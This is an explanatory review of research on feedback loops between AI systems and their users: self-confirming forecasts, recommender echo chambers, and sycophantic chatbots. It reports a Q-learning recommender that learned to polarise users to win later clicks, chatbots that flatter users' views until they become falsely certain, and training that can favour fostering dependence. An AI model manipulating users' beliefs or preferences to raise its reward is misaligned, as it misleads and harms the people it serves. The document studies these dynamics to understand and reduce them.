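These patterns match the theory but do not show that the models shared the learner's restricted assumption. A greedy learner with a short memory could also keep choosing whichever option did well early. A companion experiment shows more directly how an assumption can override data. The models chose between a safe action worth 10 points and a risky one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if it was detected. Models whose instructions led them to assume a very low risk of detection kept choosing the risky action nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain.

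### When the answer changes the facts

In a thought experiment from online discussions of AI safety, a donor has written a cheque for £1 million and asks you to predict the amount. The donor will then replace it with a cheque for £1 less than your prediction, but never less than zero, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds £1 to your prediction, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The original amount doesn't affect either answer. In Hardt's model, the feedback strength here is 1, so even a stable signal of £1 accumulates until it reaches a limit.

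Real donors are less perverse, and most forecasts barely affect the outcomes they predict. The exceptions are forecasts that lead people to change their plans. If a trusted adviser predicts that a company will make no profit next year, the owner may close it, which would make the prediction come true.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with several self-confirming forecasts. A newspaper's AI system announces the probability p of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability becomes

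p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the system forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the true probability matches the forecast. If it starts at 50%, the true probability is 47.6%, and repeated correction lowers the forecast to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the true probability is 71.8%, and repeated correction raises the forecast to 90%. In both cases, the newspaper's records will eventually show perfectly calibrated forecasts, even though bank runs are nine times as likely in the second case as in the first.

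Forecasters are normally rewarded using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a person who reports her true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Among the three self-confirming forecasts, 10% and 90% each have an expected Brier score of 0.09, while 60% has 0.24. The rule therefore gives the same better score to both extreme forecasts, although the bank will probably survive under one and fail under the other.

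A scoring rule may even reward inaccuracy, as with the coin whose best-scoring forecast was too high. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this generally happens when forecasts influence outcomes. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. For questions with two outcomes, some rules can bring the error as close to zero as desired, but they make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error entirely.

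They suggest fitting the forecast to current outcomes, as ordinary retraining does, without rewarding the system for changing those outcomes. This training doesn't favor one self-confirming forecast over another, but the starting point can still determine which one the system reaches, as with the bank.

### Models that stop asking questions

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which language models ran short of information during training. The models had to ask questions before answering. In one task, a model questions a simulated patient and then picks a diagnosis. The model receives a reward only at the end, for a correct answer.

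Rewards often rose during training, but the questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so. Zou and colleagues call this self-locking and explain it by two weaknesses that sustain each other. A model that makes poor use of answers gets about the same reward for good and bad questions, so training doesn't favour good ones. If it asks bad questions, it also gets few useful answers to learn from. When the researchers passed the same questions and answers to a system that was better at drawing conclusions, good questions were much more closely associated with reward.

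They also replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the model's accuracy by 10.75 percentage points before training, but by only 5.5 after. The model had become better at diagnosis while relying less on what the patient told it. It also stuck to its initial judgement more often, as its consistency score rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

AReW, a proposed remedy, labels each step of a conversation. A question gets +1 if it draws out new information and −1 if it doesn't. An update gets +1 if the model's confidence in the correct answer rises and −1 if it falls. Training then shifts credit from the negative steps to the positive ones, without changing the final reward. The table gives test scores on the five tasks with right-or-wrong rewards for two small open models trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

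| Task | Qwen 7B, ordinary training | Qwen 7B, AReW | Llama 8B, ordinary training | Llama 8B, AReW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 24.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
| Medical diagnosis | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

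According to Zou and colleagues' theory, the labels should help only if they are right more than half the time. But when the researchers flipped half of the labels at random, the three-attribute score was 30.3, well above the 18.3 from ordinary training. Some of the gain may therefore come from disturbing the training process rather than from the information in the labels.

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the same group, describes a "belief trap", a state in which a model's understanding of the problem is so wrong that further questions are not expected to bring progress. The training algorithm estimates how promising a conversation looks at each turn and credits a question with the later changes in that estimate. In a trap the estimate keeps falling, and the decline counts against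 earlier questions. If the useless part of the conversation is long enough, training penalises a good early question.

The T3 method cuts off a training conversation when progress stalls. In a task of identifying hidden logic circuits, it stops after three turns that fail to eliminate any candidate. In a puzzle game, it stops when the judge answers "unknown" five times in a row. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, T3 raised accuracy on the circuits from 61.7% to 77.8% under the PPO training algorithm, and accuracy at guessing a hidden number from 61.3% to 91.4% under a different one, GRPO. It also cut the amount of text generated in training by up to 34%.

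The movie recommendation task gives the clearest evidence that ordinary training can do damage. The untrained model picked the right film 27.7% of the time. Ordinary training with three algorithms lowered this to 24.3%, 12.0% and 14.7%. With T3, the figures were 38.0%, 32.7% and 55.7%.

The stopping rule needs to be chosen carefully. Giving circuit conversations a 10% chance of ending at each step raised accuracy to 69.0%, but a 50% chance reduced it to 13.2%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained little from T3, perhaps because it fell into traps before it could learn anything.

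These models were rewarded for correct answers, not for pleasing users, and simple rules or another language model played the user. The experiments therefore show that a shortage of information can arise even when the reward is for being correct. AReW's labels for updates and T3's stopping rule for movie recommendations both require the correct answer, so a developer who has only approval ratings couldn't use either in that form. But AReW's label for questions requires only that the user reveal something new, so a developer could use it to reward a chatbot for asking the woman with doubts about the flu shot where she had heard about the danger.

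### Why exploration needs a truthful reward

In the bandit example, exploration favors the truthful chatbot because users prefer correction. Suppose instead that correction has a known approval rate of 60% and agreement has a true rate of 70%. A developer who tries agreement three times has the same 21.6% chance of abandoning it for good, and that mistake leaves them with the truthful chatbot. After 100 trials, the chance of this mistake is only about 1%, because more exploration makes the system better at finding whatever people approve of.

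Changed judges create a further difficulty. Suppose new users would approve of correction 70% of the time, but users who have spent months with an agreeable chatbot would do so only 50% of the time. A developer who finally tests correction on the existing users will measure 50%, and the measurement will be accurate. Testing it on new users would reveal the difference, though not which answer is true. (Recommender systems have faced a similar problem with exploration.)

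### Rewards that do not depend on approval

A developer can avoid this dependence by rewarding something other than approval. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report from a project in the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, tests several such rewards and measures.

The most direct option is to ask a model for probabilities and score them against what happens. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a model that states 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while one that states 90% has a score of 0.25 (lower is better), even if users like its confidence. In the project, reinforcement learning on the Brier score improved forecasts of world events more than training the model to imitate examples did. The model's stated probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely, and it got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It also became somewhat less inclined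 to put acceptability ahead of evidence, although the reward didn't target this.

Brier scores work best when the forecast cannot affect the outcome, which makes them well suited to questions about vaccines. A developer could ask a model to predict the results of a new safety trial and score the prediction when the results arrive. Their main limitation is that many questions have no outcome to check, or none for years.

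For questions like these, the project's researchers listed the points in a human-written discussion and rewarded a model for the share it mentioned, without penalising it for adding new points or reaching a different conclusion. The trained model improved on unfamiliar subjects and measures, apparently by raising more considerations rather than judging them better. A sycophantic chatbot that mentioned only the allergic reaction would score poorly if the human discussion also cited the study that found no link with autism.

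Another measure relies on the principle that a rational reasoner's current opinion shouldn't predict which way further reasoning will move it. If a model starts at 70% on many questions and ends at 80% on average after reasoning, its reasoning is biased towards its initial view. The test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but a model whose estimates never change also passes.

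Consistency is a weaker guide, because a set of false beliefs can be perfectly consistent. The researchers measured how well a second model could predict each answer from the first model's other answers, and found that more predictable models tended to rank higher on LMArena. But LMArena ranks models by users' votes, so this check again relies on approval.

These measures don't reflect a single quality that training can increase. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Rewarding considerations first and Brier scores afterwards also worked poorly, although the two seem complementary. The researchers describe their results as preliminary. For now, a developer who wants a truth-seeking chatbot would need several checks, and at least some of them would have to come from outside the conversations the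 chatbot has already shaped.

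## What did recommender systems show about users who change?

Researchers first studied this kind of loop in recommender systems, years before most people had used a chatbot. A news feed or video platform predicts what each person will click on, shows it to them and learns from their clicks, which play the same role as a thumbs-up for a chatbot.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "echo chambers" from "filter bubbles", which people often blame on these systems without separating the two. An echo chamber is a change in the user, whose interest in something grows or shrinks because she keeps seeing it, while a filter bubble is a limit on what the system shows her.

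A filter bubble can form even if nobody's tastes change. Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, trained a film recommender on 94,157 real ratings and then simulated 40 rounds of recommending, rating and retraining. They assumed that users watched whatever the system recommended and gave it exactly the rating the system had predicted. By the tenth round, the average difference between a user's films, measured with tags such as "futuristic" and "humorous", had fallen by about 7%. One user's varied recommendations had become mostly science fiction and war films by the last round. The researchers also looked for ratings that a single user could give to widen her recommendations again, but none of their methods worked. Because the simulated viewers never disliked a film that the system expected them to enjoy, as real viewers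 often do, their ratings could not correct the model.

### Interests that run to extremes

Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when the user does change. In their model, the user has an interest in each item, written μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. An item can be a single video or a whole category, such as videos about vaccines. At each step the recommender shows her a few items, she clicks on some of them, and her interest in each item she saw may change.

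In the simplest version, each showing changes her interest by a fixed rule:

μ_next = (1 + k)μ + c.

If c = 0 and k = 0.1, interest moves 10% further from zero with every showing. After 25 showings, the same recommendations will have turned a user who started at 0.1 into a fan, with interest above 1, and a user who started at −0.1 into an opponent, with interest below −1. If k is −0.1, both users' interest shrinks toward zero. In general, interest settles at −c/k when k is between −2 and 0. When k is positive, interest moves away from that point exponentially unless it starts exactly there.

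Real people are less predictable, so the main theorems include chance in each change of interest. They concern "degeneracy", in which interests move arbitrarily far from where they began. Degeneracy is weak if interests eventually exceed any given limit but may return to normal at times, and strong if they eventually stay beyond any given limit.

The theorem on weak degeneracy assumes that some threshold exists. When interest is at or above it, another showing must have some chance of raising interest, and when interest is at or below it, some chance of lowering interest. These chances must also vary smoothly. For any two limits, such as −10 and 10, the proof shows that a long enough run of showings always has some minimum chance of carrying interest past one of them. If that chance is 1% per run, the probability of staying inside the limits for 1,000 runs is only about 0.004%.

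Weak degeneracy is an easy condition to meet. An interest that rose or fell by one point with each toss of a fair coin would be weakly degenerate, although nothing would be reinforcing it.

Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest be limited in size. Once interest is high enough, it must rise on average by at least some fixed amount per showing, and once it is low enough, it must fall on average by at least some fixed amount. Under these conditions, interest moves to one extreme and stays there. A person who gets bored with a topic after seeing too much of it doesn't meet these conditions.

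Both theorems also assume that the recommender never stops showing the item, and that the user's interest in one item doesn't affect her interest in any other. Jiang and colleagues show that the results also hold when interest has a minimum and a maximum. A degenerate interest then gets ever closer to one of the two.

### Why better prediction makes it worse

Jiang and colleagues compared ways of choosing items by simulating a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The user clicked on an item with probability σ(μ), the same function that turns reward-model scores into choices. A click raised interest in the item and a skip lowered it by the same amount, which differed between items and was at most 0.01. At μ = 1, for example, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest in an item with the largest change rises by an average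 of 0.0046 per showing.

They tested five recommenders:

- The "optimal oracle" served the items whose interest could change fastest.
- The ordinary oracle knew the user's current interests exactly and served the five highest.
- Two standard bandit methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, learned from clicks and continued to explore.
- The random recommender ignored her interests.

The optimal oracle drove users' interests to extremes fastest by far, followed in order by the ordinary oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random serving. Because the optimal oracle ignored whether the user liked an item, it also drove some interests towards strong dislike.

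The update rule in this simulation implies that interest runs to an extreme for only some items, although Jiang and colleagues state that it does for all of them. They drew each item's change in interest at random from −0.01 to 0.01, so about half the changes are negative. For those items, a click lowers interest and a skip raises it, which keeps pulling interest back towards zero. Recommenders that follow interest soon drop these items for ones where clicks raise interest.

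With every recommender except the random one, the items served quickly narrowed to about five, while the user's interest in them kept growing. Her clicks would eventually level off even if her interest kept growing, because at an interest of μ = 5 she already clicks 99.3% of the time, and a further rise to 50 would barely change that. A developer looking at the clicks would see a stable system with very satisfied users.

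Better prediction speeds this up because an accurate recommender shows the user what she already likes. She is likely to click on it, the click strengthens her interest, and the item becomes an even better choice to show next. A less accurate recommender slows the process because it shows her some items she will skip.

When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the ordinary oracle's rankings, users' interests ran to extremes faster, even though this exploration should have slowed them. Without noise, the oracle kept serving the items that the user liked most at the start. The noise made it sometimes try other items, and the user's interest in some of those grew faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process.

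Enlarging the pool to as many as 10,000 items also had mixed effects. Interests changed more slowly with the bandit methods, because they took longer to explore, and with the random recommender, because it repeated itself less. They changed faster with the two oracles, because a bigger pool contains more items that shift interests strongly.

The most reliable remedy was to keep adding items to the pool indefinitely, so the system can limit how often it shows any one item. A system that fills five places at each step and shows each item at most 100 times needs one new item every 20 steps. If new items arrive ever more slowly, the system will eventually exceed any such limit.

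In simulations of 10,000 steps, a pool that grew at a steady rate stopped the drift under random serving, UCB and Thompson sampling. Growth with the square root of time seemed to be enough for random serving and nearly enough for UCB. But at that rate a random recommender still shows each original item about 130 times in 10,000 steps, and the count keeps rising, so the drift has probably slowed rather than stopped. Neither oracle improved enough at any growth rate, because nothing made them serve the new items.

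### Recommenders that gain by changing people

In Jiang and colleagues' model, the ordinary oracle changes the user as a side effect of recommending what she likes now, without accounting for what she will like later. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a whole session can get more clicks by changing her, so training can favour recommendations because of their effect on her.

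Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to describe a recommender changing the person who clicks rather than the rule that turns clicks into reward. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend if recommendations did not change people's preferences.

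Their experiment simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed, based on research into polarisation on social media, that articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a maximum of 75%. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total reward each action will eventually bring, and tested it on 10,000 sessions with each user.

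With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly recommended left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it switched to right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. It then recommended left-wing articles to the user, who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not polarise the centrist user because it would have gained nothing by doing so.

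Showing a user articles they are less likely to click can increase total clicks later. Suppose seven right-wing articles raise the left-wing user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 60%. Each of the seven gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing article would, for a total loss of 2.1. The higher rate then brings three extra clicks over the next 15 left-wing articles. A recommender judged only on the next click would never show the right-wing articles.

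The gain was small in the experiment as well. A simple alternative achieved a similar total by recommending at random for ten steps and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Every training run still produced the polarising strategy, which also worked on types of user absent from training. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the opportunity to gain from polarising users into the simulation. Their result shows that a learner can find such an opportunity, but it doesn't measure how often one arises with real users.

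One possible fix is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original tastes predicts, not for her actual clicks. The drawback, Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, is that if she develops an interest in politics for reasons of her own, the system will keep recommending content that fits her old tastes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training on immediate reward only can fail to prevent the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. A news recommender can cause one by changing what its readers like or by driving some of them away, and either change can improve its accuracy if the readers it ends up with are easier to predict. The incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and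 "revealed" if training would lead the learner to act on it.

The researchers tested for hidden incentives with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. They trained the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

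They then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners often began to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed. Each still optimized only for the current round, but those that happened to cooperate entered later rounds with an advantage, so they scored better and were copied.

Even without this selection, a Q-learning agent that ignored future reward cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation appears in its records alongside the higher rewards that the earlier cooperation earned.

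Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service, where showing people a topic increased their interest in it and people who disliked the top story used the service less. Across 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually came to consist of a single type of reader, and this happened sooner with population-based training. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training changed interests more only when accuracy was above 60%, so weaker recommenders did not seem to benefit from the incentive.

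Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the news service.

These results matter for chatbots because a developer can create the same kind of selection without intending to. Suppose a developer trains each version only on ratings of individual replies, then releases whichever version brings the most users back after a month. The developer could end up releasing a version that makes people more dependent, even though no single rating rewarded dependence. Krueger and colleagues warn that whenever training uses human feedback, changing people's preferences is one way to improve the score.

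### What happened on real feeds

The first large tests on real platforms did not support a common account of polarisation, in which people click on posts that match their politics, the algorithm shows them more of the same, and their views become more extreme. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not make their attitudes less polarised or extreme, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts. Replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed had no detectable political effect either.

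These experiments removed an algorithm that people might already have used for years. If it had changed them early on, removing it would not necessarily change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

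For those people, switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it had no significant effect on their political views.

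The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. These follows still affect what users see without the algorithm, because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of the people who had been switched would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. These users were path-dependent in the sense used earlier, since the accounts they followed depended partly on which feed they had been given.

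This result calls for caution because people had originally chosen their own feeds, and those who started on the chronological one may have been easier to influence. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but differences in personality could still explain it. The change in views also fits the standard account only partly. The algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone and mainly affected Republicans and independents. A loop that amplified each person's own leanings should have made Democrats more liberal, but their views barely moved. The experiment found no significant effect on hostility between the parties in either direction.

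The evidence from YouTube points to larger effects on viewing than on opinion. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 8,883 people took part in four experiments on an imitation of the site, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos in a session averaging about 23 minutes. After each video, a balanced algorithm offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the side of the last video and one from the other.

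The slanted algorithm clearly changed what people watched. Compared with the balanced algorithm, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. Most effects on attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero. The largest detectable shifts were 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, in one of the three experiments. A fourth experiment, which assigned people to increasingly extreme videos, did not shift attitudes substantially either. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on small, vulnerable groups.

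Audits of YouTube itself have had conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment with 108 students in which personalised recommendations reinforced political beliefs. But Liu and colleagues analysed transcripts of videos and their real recommendations, and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. They also cite a study of automated accounts with extremist viewing histories, in which YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the history once an account switched to moderate videos. Noordeh and colleagues' simulated user could not escape her bubble by changing her ratings, so their model seems to overstate how hard this is in real systems.

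Other experiments that changed the kind of content in a feed had small effects on feelings towards the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X before the 2024 US election. After a three-day baseline, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic views up or down their feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but that effect was gone by the final survey.

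Piccardi and colleagues' data give mixed support to the idea that engagement drives the loop. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so an algorithm that optimises for engagement would probably favour them. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and moving them up or down the feed had no measurable effect on how much people used X.

The largest and longest of these experiments was *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). For up to six months around the same election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. Together the alternatives lowered an index of partisan hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the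 other by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers suspect that these effects had levelled off, because users take about three months to adjust to a platform change. They found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

None of these experiments found people moving to extremes. That doesn't refute Jiang and colleagues' theorems, which describe interest in a topic. Interest is closer to what people watch and follow than to what they believe. The experiments do suggest that the conditions for strong degeneracy rarely hold for political opinions, at least over weeks or months. People also hear from friends, newspapers and other websites, which the model leaves out.

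The experiments also do not measure part of the loop. They changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while each platform continued to train its algorithm on everyone. If years of retraining had shifted everyone's tastes, comparing the treatment and control groups would not reveal it, because both would have shifted. Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would have larger effects if a platform adopted them for all users, partly because content creators would adapt to the new ranking.

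### From feeds to conversations

A recommender can only choose from what other people have made. If nobody has published a video blaming the flu shot for a symptom like the one that worries the woman in the earlier example, a video platform cannot recommend one. A chatbot can write that explanation in seconds and fit it to her age, medical history and last objection, so its pool of possible responses is in effect unlimited. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a larger pool of items made accurate recommenders more harmful because it contained more items with a strong pull on users.

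A chatbot's unlimited pool of replies differs from the ever-growing pool that prevented degeneration, because new wording does not make a new item. If the item is the claim that the flu shot is dangerous, a hundred different replies supporting it count as a hundred showings. To apply the remedy, a developer would have to limit how often the chatbot returned to a claim without adding evidence, which is much harder to measure than how often a platform has shown a video.

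Users also tell a chatbot what they believe. The Q-learning recommender took about a quarter of each session to infer which side a user was on, whereas the woman states her suspicion in her first message. A policy that gained reward from reinforcing or shifting her view could start doing so immediately.

The small effects found in experiments on feeds are only weak evidence that chatbots have small effects on opinion. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day from many different accounts, and only about a tenth were of the hostile kind. Even the slanted algorithm in Liu and colleagues' experiments offered one opposing video in four. A sycophantic chatbot gives a single reply, which may contain no opposing view. Experiments on feeds cannot show whether this makes a chatbot more persuasive than a feed.

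Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests a test for chatbots that remember past conversations. A stored summary of a user's beliefs could work like a list of followed accounts, so a sycophantic model's influence might remain after a better model replaces it. A developer could test this by giving the new model to some users with their stored history and to others without it.

Jiang and colleagues say a main limitation of their work is that interests are hard to observe directly, because a click is only an indirect sign of what a person wants. Dialogue gives researchers more direct evidence, because users often tell a chatbot what they think in their own words. With users' consent, a developer could track whether doubts about the flu shot grew from month to month, and whether they grew faster among people using the more agreeable version.

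## What happens when a chatbot and its users adapt to each other?

The fastest feedback loop is a single conversation. In Chandra and colleagues' model of one, a user who follows the rules of probability exactly can still become certain of something false.

### One conversation with an unchanging chatbot

The user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model, they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

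1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of news. Each has a probability of 3/5 of suggesting that vaccines are safe and 2/5 of suggesting that they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing news if necessary. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
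4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. In each conversation, the user started out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous and talked for 100 rounds. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure at any point.

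A user who starts with even odds that vaccines are dangerous doesn't need many replies to become 99% sure that they are. If she believes the chatbot is impartial, she takes bad news about vaccines to be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if they are dangerous as if they are safe. Each piece of bad news therefore multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5, and each piece of good news divides them by 1.5. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1. She passes that with a surplus of twelve pieces of bad news, which gives odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1 (99.2%). A surplus of eleven gives about 86 to 1.

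With a fully sycophantic chatbot, half of the users reached false certainty. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. The rules of the model also let us calculate an upper limit for a conversation of any length:

| Rate of sycophancy (π) | Users who could ever reach 99% false certainty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 50% |

The steep rise comes from a tipping point. If q is the user's current belief that vaccines are dangerous, the next reply supports that belief with probability

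0.4(1 − π) + πq.

This is more than one half when q is above 0.4 + 0.1/π. Above this tipping point, the conversation on average moves her further from the truth. At π = 0.5 the tipping point is 60%, which an undecided user reaches after a single misleading reply. When π is below 1/6, there is no tipping point, because the formula gives a value above 100%. Some users will still become certain of the falsehood by chance, but they will tend to drift back if the conversation continues.

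Chandra and colleagues attribute the result at full sycophancy to the opinion the user voices first. In their model, however, that opinion only makes her more likely to end up on that side. After one validating reply she is 60% sure of it, so she has a 40% chance of voicing the opposite view next. Continuing the calculation gives her about a 74% chance of ending up certain of her first opinion.

For comparison, the researchers simulated a chatbot that invented news at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also misled some users, but always fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did when it invented news equally often.

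### Truthful replies and warned users

Preventing the chatbot from inventing anything helps, but it can still choose which true news to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic chatbot can support her truthfully whenever at least one of its two pieces of news is bad. It therefore has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of reporting bad news, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot that picks at random.

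If this truthful chatbot is sycophantic in every round, the tipping point rises from 50% to about 71%. An undecided user passes it only after a surplus of three misleading replies. The upper limit on false certainty falls from 50% to about 15%. In this model, eliminating every fabricated claim would remove much of the danger, but far from all of it.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has been warned about sycophancy. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often this one is sycophantic (π), so she estimates π and the danger of vaccines together. Far fewer of these users reached false certainty, though the rate was still above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined at higher values of π because constant validation is easy to notice.

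Warning a user that a chatbot may be sycophantic can't protect her completely. The chatbot is sometimes impartial, so she can learn from its replies and gives them some weight, and a run of misleading ones can still make her 99% sure of a falsehood. But if she starts at 50% and interprets the evidence correctly, probability theory limits the chance of this ever happening to 1 in 99, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she considers possible.

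When the researchers combined both protections, warned users were more vulnerable to the truthful sycophant than to the one that invented news. The researchers suggest that selective reporting leaves fewer statistical traces than fabrication. The remaining effect is small, but they quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's point that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

The developer never retrains the chatbot in these simulations, and π stays the same. The chatbot also reacts only to the user's latest opinion, whereas a real one can read its own earlier replies and build on them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this matters from 390,447 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with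 an effect that fades over time.

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took about 2.5 turns to halve, and on average it was the largest of the four influences in the model. A version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the logs much worse, so the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's next ones, though this doesn't prove that they caused them. These results suggest that a chatbot with a memory could sustain a false belief for longer than the one Chandra and colleagues simulated.

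### Retraining while preferences drift

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the slower loop, in which the developer retrains the model. In each round, the model produces several candidates and users pick the one they like best. The developer trains the next model on these picks, possibly mixed with reference data from outside the loop. Meanwhile, users come to like whatever the new model tends to produce.

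Two equations describe this. Let p(x) be the share of the model's output that consists of item x, and let w be a list of numbers describing what users like. Then

p_next(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p(x) H(x)

w_next = (1 − δ) w + δ × (average features of the new model's output).

Here η is the share of training data that comes from users' picks, p_ref is the mix of items in the reference data, and δ is how quickly preferences move. H(x) measures how much users' choices multiply the share of item x. When they choose from a very large number of candidates,

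H(x) = e^(τr(x)) / (the average of e^(τr) over the model's output),

where r(x) is how well the item matches users' preferences and τ is how choosy they are. An item that users like more than the average output gains share, and one that they like less loses it.

Wei and colleagues first consider training without reference data (η = 1). They prove that every item can be a resting point, because if the model produces only item x and users' preferences match x exactly, neither the output nor the preferences change. They also prove that an item locks in if it already has a large enough share of the output and preferences are close enough to it. Its share then approaches 100%, and all the others shrink towards zero at a geometric rate. The theorem requires that no other item has the same features, since users couldn't tell the two apart.

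Suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B, that have nothing in common. It gives A 55% of the time, and users' preferences also lean 55 to 45 towards A. With τ = 1 and δ = 0.5, preferences move halfway towards the model's output in each round.

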